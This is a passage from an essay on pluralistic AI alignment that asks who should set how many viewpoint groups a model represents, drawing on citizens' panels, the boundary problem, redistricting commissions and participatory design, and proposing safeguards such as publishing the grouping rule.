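Letting users choose the number respects their autonomy and accommodates their different needs. A student preparing for a debate may want five positions on a question, while someone checking a fact may want one. Du's results suggest that models can leave a decision to users if instructed to.

A user's choice of number can affect other people, which seems a stronger reason to limit that choice than the usual worry that people will choose to hear only their own side. A council officer who asks for two perspectives on a parking scheme and copies the answer into a public report has set the number for every resident who reads it. A developer could let people choose freely in private conversations and keep a minimum for documents meant for the public, although it often won't know where an answer will end up.

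Users also have little control over training, so they can't rely on getting C's view if the developer merged C's data with B's. They should probably control how many positions they see, but somebody else has to make sure those positions are available.

### Affected groups

C's members know that statements 9 and 10 matter to them, while an analyst would need hundreds of respondents to find that out. People can also explain which distinctions a survey is missing. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project on images of public spaces with 30 community organisations. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as accessibility and comfort. The training method then used majority votes to turn judgments on these criteria into simple preferences between pairs of images, although many comparisons had been neutral. Some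 of the knowledge that participants had contributed to the criteria was lost in this step.

It is often unclear who can speak for a group. A residents' association might represent the homeowners in C and ignore the renters, and there is no association for a group that an algorithm has just discovered. Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights or responsibilities a decision materially affects, but someone has to judge which groups meet that definition.

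Some groups, such as Indigenous nations with their own governments, already have institutions that can speak for them. For others, an organiser could choose representatives at random from people who say they belong. Limiting what representatives decide would also help. A group has a strong claim to correct a model's description of its views, but a much weaker claim to decide how much space it gets relative to others, since every group would have a reason to ask for more.

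Participation can also become a burden. Mushkani warns about unpaid work and consultation fatigue, and recommends paying people, translating materials and requiring organisers to respond to what participants tell them.

### Citizens' panels

Random selection gives everyone an equal chance of taking part, and the people selected aren't selling a product or seeking re-election. Panels also have time to learn about a subject that most voters would never study. In 2004, British Columbia asked 160 randomly selected citizens to review its electoral system, which affects how many parties can win seats. After months of study and public hearings, they recommended a more proportional system. In a referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, but the province required 60%, so the old system stayed.

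A panel of this kind costs millions of dollars, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading AI model. Its lack of clear authority is a more serious objection than its cost. A company could praise the panel's recommendation and ignore it, and voters who disagreed with the panel couldn't remove its members. A company or legislature could commit in advance to adopting the result, or to putting it to a public vote with a threshold known from the start.

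### Regulators and legislatures

A legislature has authority from voters to make rules that bind even people who disagree, and it can compel an unwilling company to comply. If the number of viewpoints a model represents affects how millions of people learn about politics, it is reasonable to treat setting that number as a public decision.

But people in power also have an interest in which views the public sees. A governing party with one main rival might prefer a two-viewpoint rule if a third party were growing. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by setting the procedure and leaving the number to an independent regulator whose members serve fixed terms. This still requires a government that respects the regulator's independence, and it works badly across borders. A chatbot used in 100 countries could follow each country's rule, but some of those rules would serve as censorship.

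### The regress argument

Handing the decision to the public means choosing which members of the public take part. This leads to an argument that no choice of groups can be fair:

1. A partition is legitimate only if it results from a fair procedure.
2. A procedure is fair only if its participants represent everyone the partition affects.
3. Nobody can tell whether participants are representative without deciding which differences between people matter.
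4. Deciding which differences matter means choosing a partition.
5. By the first premise, that partition also needs a fair procedure, and so on without end.

Political theorists call a related difficulty the boundary problem. As Frederick Whelan argued in 1983, a people can't decide democratically who belongs to it, because it would first have to decide who could vote.

Suppose the people in the ten-statement survey vote on whether a model should have two equally weighted groups or three. A's members prefer two, which gives them half the influence instead of a third. B and C largely agree with each other, so their members prefer three, which gives them two-thirds of the influence together.

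| How people vote | Result |
|---|---|
| One vote per person | Two groups win, 60 to 40 |
| One vote each for A, B and C | Three groups win, 2 to 1 |
| One vote each for A and the merged group | Tie |

The result depends on which groups people recognised before the vote.

### Ways to stop the regress

Random selection avoids the third premise. An organiser who gives everyone the same chance of being chosen needs a list of the population but doesn't have to decide which differences matter. A random panel of 100 people would almost certainly include members of C, and would include at least five about 98% of the time. Smaller minorities are more likely to be left out. A group with 1% of the population would have no members on 37% of such panels.

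The bigger difficulty is that most people decline. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues reported in 2021 that usually only 2–5% of those invited to a citizens' panel are willing to take part. If C's members accept half as often as everyone else, they make up 5.3% of the volunteers instead of 10%. Organisers correct for this with quotas for traits such as age and education, so they have to choose groups again. British Columbia's organisers selected equal numbers of men and women from each district, then added two Indigenous members because the first draw had produced none.

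The same problem affects panels of models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of personal reward models that together choose between possible answers. It suggests that the jury should represent the people a decision affects, but leaves better ways of selecting it to future work.

Another solution is to let people say which group they belong to. In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent can register on either the Māori roll or the general roll, and since 1993 the number of Māori seats in parliament has depended partly on how many choose the Māori roll. The number of Māori seats has risen from four to seven. An AI developer could similarly let respondents in B decide whether C's description fits them better. But the law still defines who may join the Māori roll, and people can only choose a group that someone has already proposed.

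It also matters whose opinion counts. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) studies rules for combining people's opinions about which labels apply to something, when more than one can. It proves that if a rule judges each label separately, treats everyone equally, and accepts a label only when it has a supporter whose opinion is enough by itself, then the rule must accept every label that anyone proposes. Self-identification avoids this by giving each person authority over only their own label.

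A developer could also start with a default and let people appeal against it. This contradicts the first premise, because people's ability to change a partition could make it legitimate even if its origin was arbitrary. Mushkani calls a similar idea "provisional consensus", which relies on public reasons, a record of dissent and a way to revise decisions. The default still has an advantage, since most people never appeal and C's members may not know that the software merged them with B. The process would be fairer if the developer had to defend the merger, instead of C having to disprove it.

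Finally, a constitutional rule could fix the standard in advance and make it hard to change. A rule such as "any view held by 5% of people gets a place" is easier to accept before anyone knows which groups will benefit. Economists have studied which rules would survive a vote on replacing them, and *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) draws on that work. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no rival would defeat it in a vote held under that same rule. In the example above, giving each person one vote keeps two groups, while giving each of three groups one vote keeps three. Both rules preserve themselves, so self-stability doesn't show that a rule is the right one.

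All of these methods depend on some earlier choice, but they need not be equally arbitrary. The first premise is too strong, because fairness can be a matter of degree. A random panel with rough quotas gives C a better chance of being heard than a software default does. Organisers could also select several panels with different quotas. If the panels recommended similar numbers, the choice of quotas would matter little. Otherwise, the public would know where the disagreement lay.

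### Lessons from electoral districts

Drawing electoral districts is a familiar case of dividing people into groups for representation. Suppose 60 voters support one party and 40 support another, and a mapmaker must create five districts of 20. If the mapmaker spreads both parties evenly, the larger party has a 12–8 majority in every district and wins all five. If the mapmaker instead fills two districts with the larger party's supporters and spreads its other 20 about evenly across the remaining three, the smaller party wins those three. The map changes the result even though no voter has moved or switched parties. Drawing districts this way for partisan advantage is called gerrymandering.

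An AI developer has more freedom than this mapmaker. American mapmakers can't choose how many congressional districts their state has, because Congress fixes the size of the House and a formula divides the seats between states. A developer can choose both the number of groups and who belongs to each, and doesn't have to make the groups equal in size. But a developer may have no favourite among the groups, and its choices are more likely to reflect cost or convenience than a plan to help one side.

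Many American states have tried to limit gerrymandering by having a commission draw their districts. *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Kenny and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect by comparing states that changed their rules between the 2010 and 2020 redistricting rounds with states that didn't. The study scored how much control each state's process gave a party, and used computer-drawn maps to account for where voters live. Moving from a legislature under one party's control to an independent commission reduced a party's unfair advantage by about half a seat per state, which is substantial because gerrymandering usually gains a party less than one or two seats per state. The share of competitive seats rose from 25% to 38%.

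How well a redistricting commission works depends partly on its powers. McCartan and colleagues found that Michigan's system, which gives parties no veto, would reduce bias more than those of Ohio and New York, where parties keep some control. Wang and Sippy's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* reached a similar conclusion from maps drawn between 2021 and 2024. Commissions did best when they had final authority and courts could review their work, while legislatures often overrode advisory commissions.

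Other evidence mostly supports redistricting commissions. Good Authority reports that courts and commissions drew less biased maps than partisan mapmakers, and that commissions drew competitive congressional districts about ten percentage points more often. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Arizona's five-member commission also increased public participation. But McCartan and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, and that several found little or no effect on bias or competition. States that adopt commissions may also differ from those that don't in ways that are hard to measure.

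A commission's independence can be temporary, as recent redistricting shows. States normally redraw their maps once a decade, after the census. In 2025, President Trump urged Republican states to do so early, and some Democratic states responded with new maps (Lee, 2026, *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle*). California voters approved Proposition 50, which temporarily replaced the independent commission's congressional map with one that favoured Democrats. Supporters defended the new districts as "emergency maps" to counter Republican gerrymanders, according to KQED's *California Democrats Rally to ‘Deliver’ on Proposition 50. Was It Really Needed?*. The map brought Democrats gains in the 2026 election (Gotta, 2026, *How Proposition 50 succeeded while Republican gerrymandering failed*).

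The Republican maps had mixed results. ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026) reports that Democrats were set to hold most of the 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn in their favour. But Rakich estimates in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (2026) that Republicans still won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. Both can be true, since Republicans could gain fewer seats than they hoped and still gain some.

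For AI, this evidence favours letting a panel make the final decision rather than only advise. A legislature could reasonably set the procedure, a randomly selected panel could choose the minimum size at which a viewpoint is guaranteed representation, and the developer's analysts could apply that minimum and publish the results. Affected groups could then appeal to a body that the developer doesn't control. The comparison with districts is only suggestive, because nobody has tested such a panel on the number of viewpoints in an AI model.

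### Procedural pluralism and decentralised alignment

Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system produces or represents diverse answers, from procedural pluralism, in which affected people have power over the categories, the evidence and the way a system combines opinions. A model could give nine well-written perspectives without letting anyone object to the nine groups behind them. The paper separates several kinds of power that organisations often describe simply as "participation". Applied to the number of viewpoints, they would mean the following:

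| Kind of power | What C's members could do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell the developer they want a separate group |
| Co-design | Help write the survey and describe the groups |
| Delegated authority | Make a defined part of the decision, such as the minimum group size |
| Veto or pause | Stop a release under agreed conditions |
| Appeal | Require a named decision-maker to answer an objection |
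| Binding review | Prevent a release until a set review is complete |

This usefully corrects vague claims about public input. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, did not even consult participants on the number of groups. Mushkani also proposes an audit that records evidence of such powers as documented, partly documented, absent or unknown.

The evidence that the audit would help is thin. It draws on 11 expert interviews and three urban projects that Mushkani worked on, and Mushkani acknowledges that nobody has shown that different auditors would reach the same results or that using the audit improves decisions. If every group could veto a release, their vetoes could also conflict, since A could block a three-group partition and C could block a two-group one. Appeals and binding reviews seem safer for most uses, with vetoes kept for cases where a group's basic rights are at stake.

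Peter and Devlin propose giving the communities that use a system more control over its alignment. They argue that developers should design for a particular context, leave room for conflicting values and give participants real influence. They compare a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game. On this approach, the chatbot might need to cover every party on the ballot, while the game character might need only one consistent outlook.

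Their criticism of existing projects is persuasive. They place all five public-input projects they review at the consultative end of the range, because participants supplied opinions but couldn't determine the final model. They also warn about "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's contributions to look inclusive without giving those people power.

Letting each community set its own number leaves open who within the community should decide. A town's most active residents could merge two viewpoints into one as easily as a company could. Communities also need money and expertise to adapt a model, so those with the fewest resources might end up with someone else's default. Local control works best when a community already has a fair way to make decisions and its choices mainly affect its own members.

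### Safeguards

Whoever makes the decision, the simplest safeguard is to publish K and the rule that produced it. A developer could state that it used three groups, that BIC selected them from a survey of 1,000 people, and that ICL would have selected two. It should also explain why it used that rule. *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that developers choose whose values to collect and how to combine them, but seldom justify those choices. People need to know about a choice before they can object to it, although publication doesn't give them the power to change the number.

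Developers should also report results under several partitions. If a model scores well with two, three and six groups, the choice of K matters little for that test. If its score drops when C has its own group, readers learn that the headline figure left C out. A developer could still select only partitions on which its model scores well, so an outside evaluator should choose at least one of them.

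People should be able to contest the group a model assigns them to. In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) suggest that a model should tell users which parts of their identity it is treating as relevant and invite them to correct it. For example, a chatbot could tell a user that it is answering from B's perspective and ask whether that fits. When they interviewed several chatbots, they found that the models sometimes invited corrections but applied their principles inconsistently.

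Correcting one person's label won't help if C doesn't exist as an option, so groups of people also need a way to challenge a merger. A petition could require the developer to collect new data and apply its published standard again. If a petition only triggered this test and didn't automatically create a new group, an organised campaign would find it harder to gain influence by splitting in two. Letting people see and dispute their political labels creates a privacy risk, because the developer has to store those labels. Storing them only with the user's consent, or on the user's own device, would reduce the risk.

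Finally, the number needs regular review, because opinions and the surveys that measure them change. More in Common's British segments shifted noticeably in five years. A review every two or three years would catch such changes, and a developer could hold one sooner if a group's size crossed a published threshold.

Experience with electoral maps suggests that the timetable needs protection too. Otherwise, a developer or government could reopen the question whenever a different number would suit it. Such limits aren't always popular. In November 2026, Colorado voters rejected restrictions on redrawing maps mid-decade (Stella, 2026, *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions*), and Maryland voters made early redrawing easier. People may support a fixed timetable in principle but abandon it when they think the other side already has.
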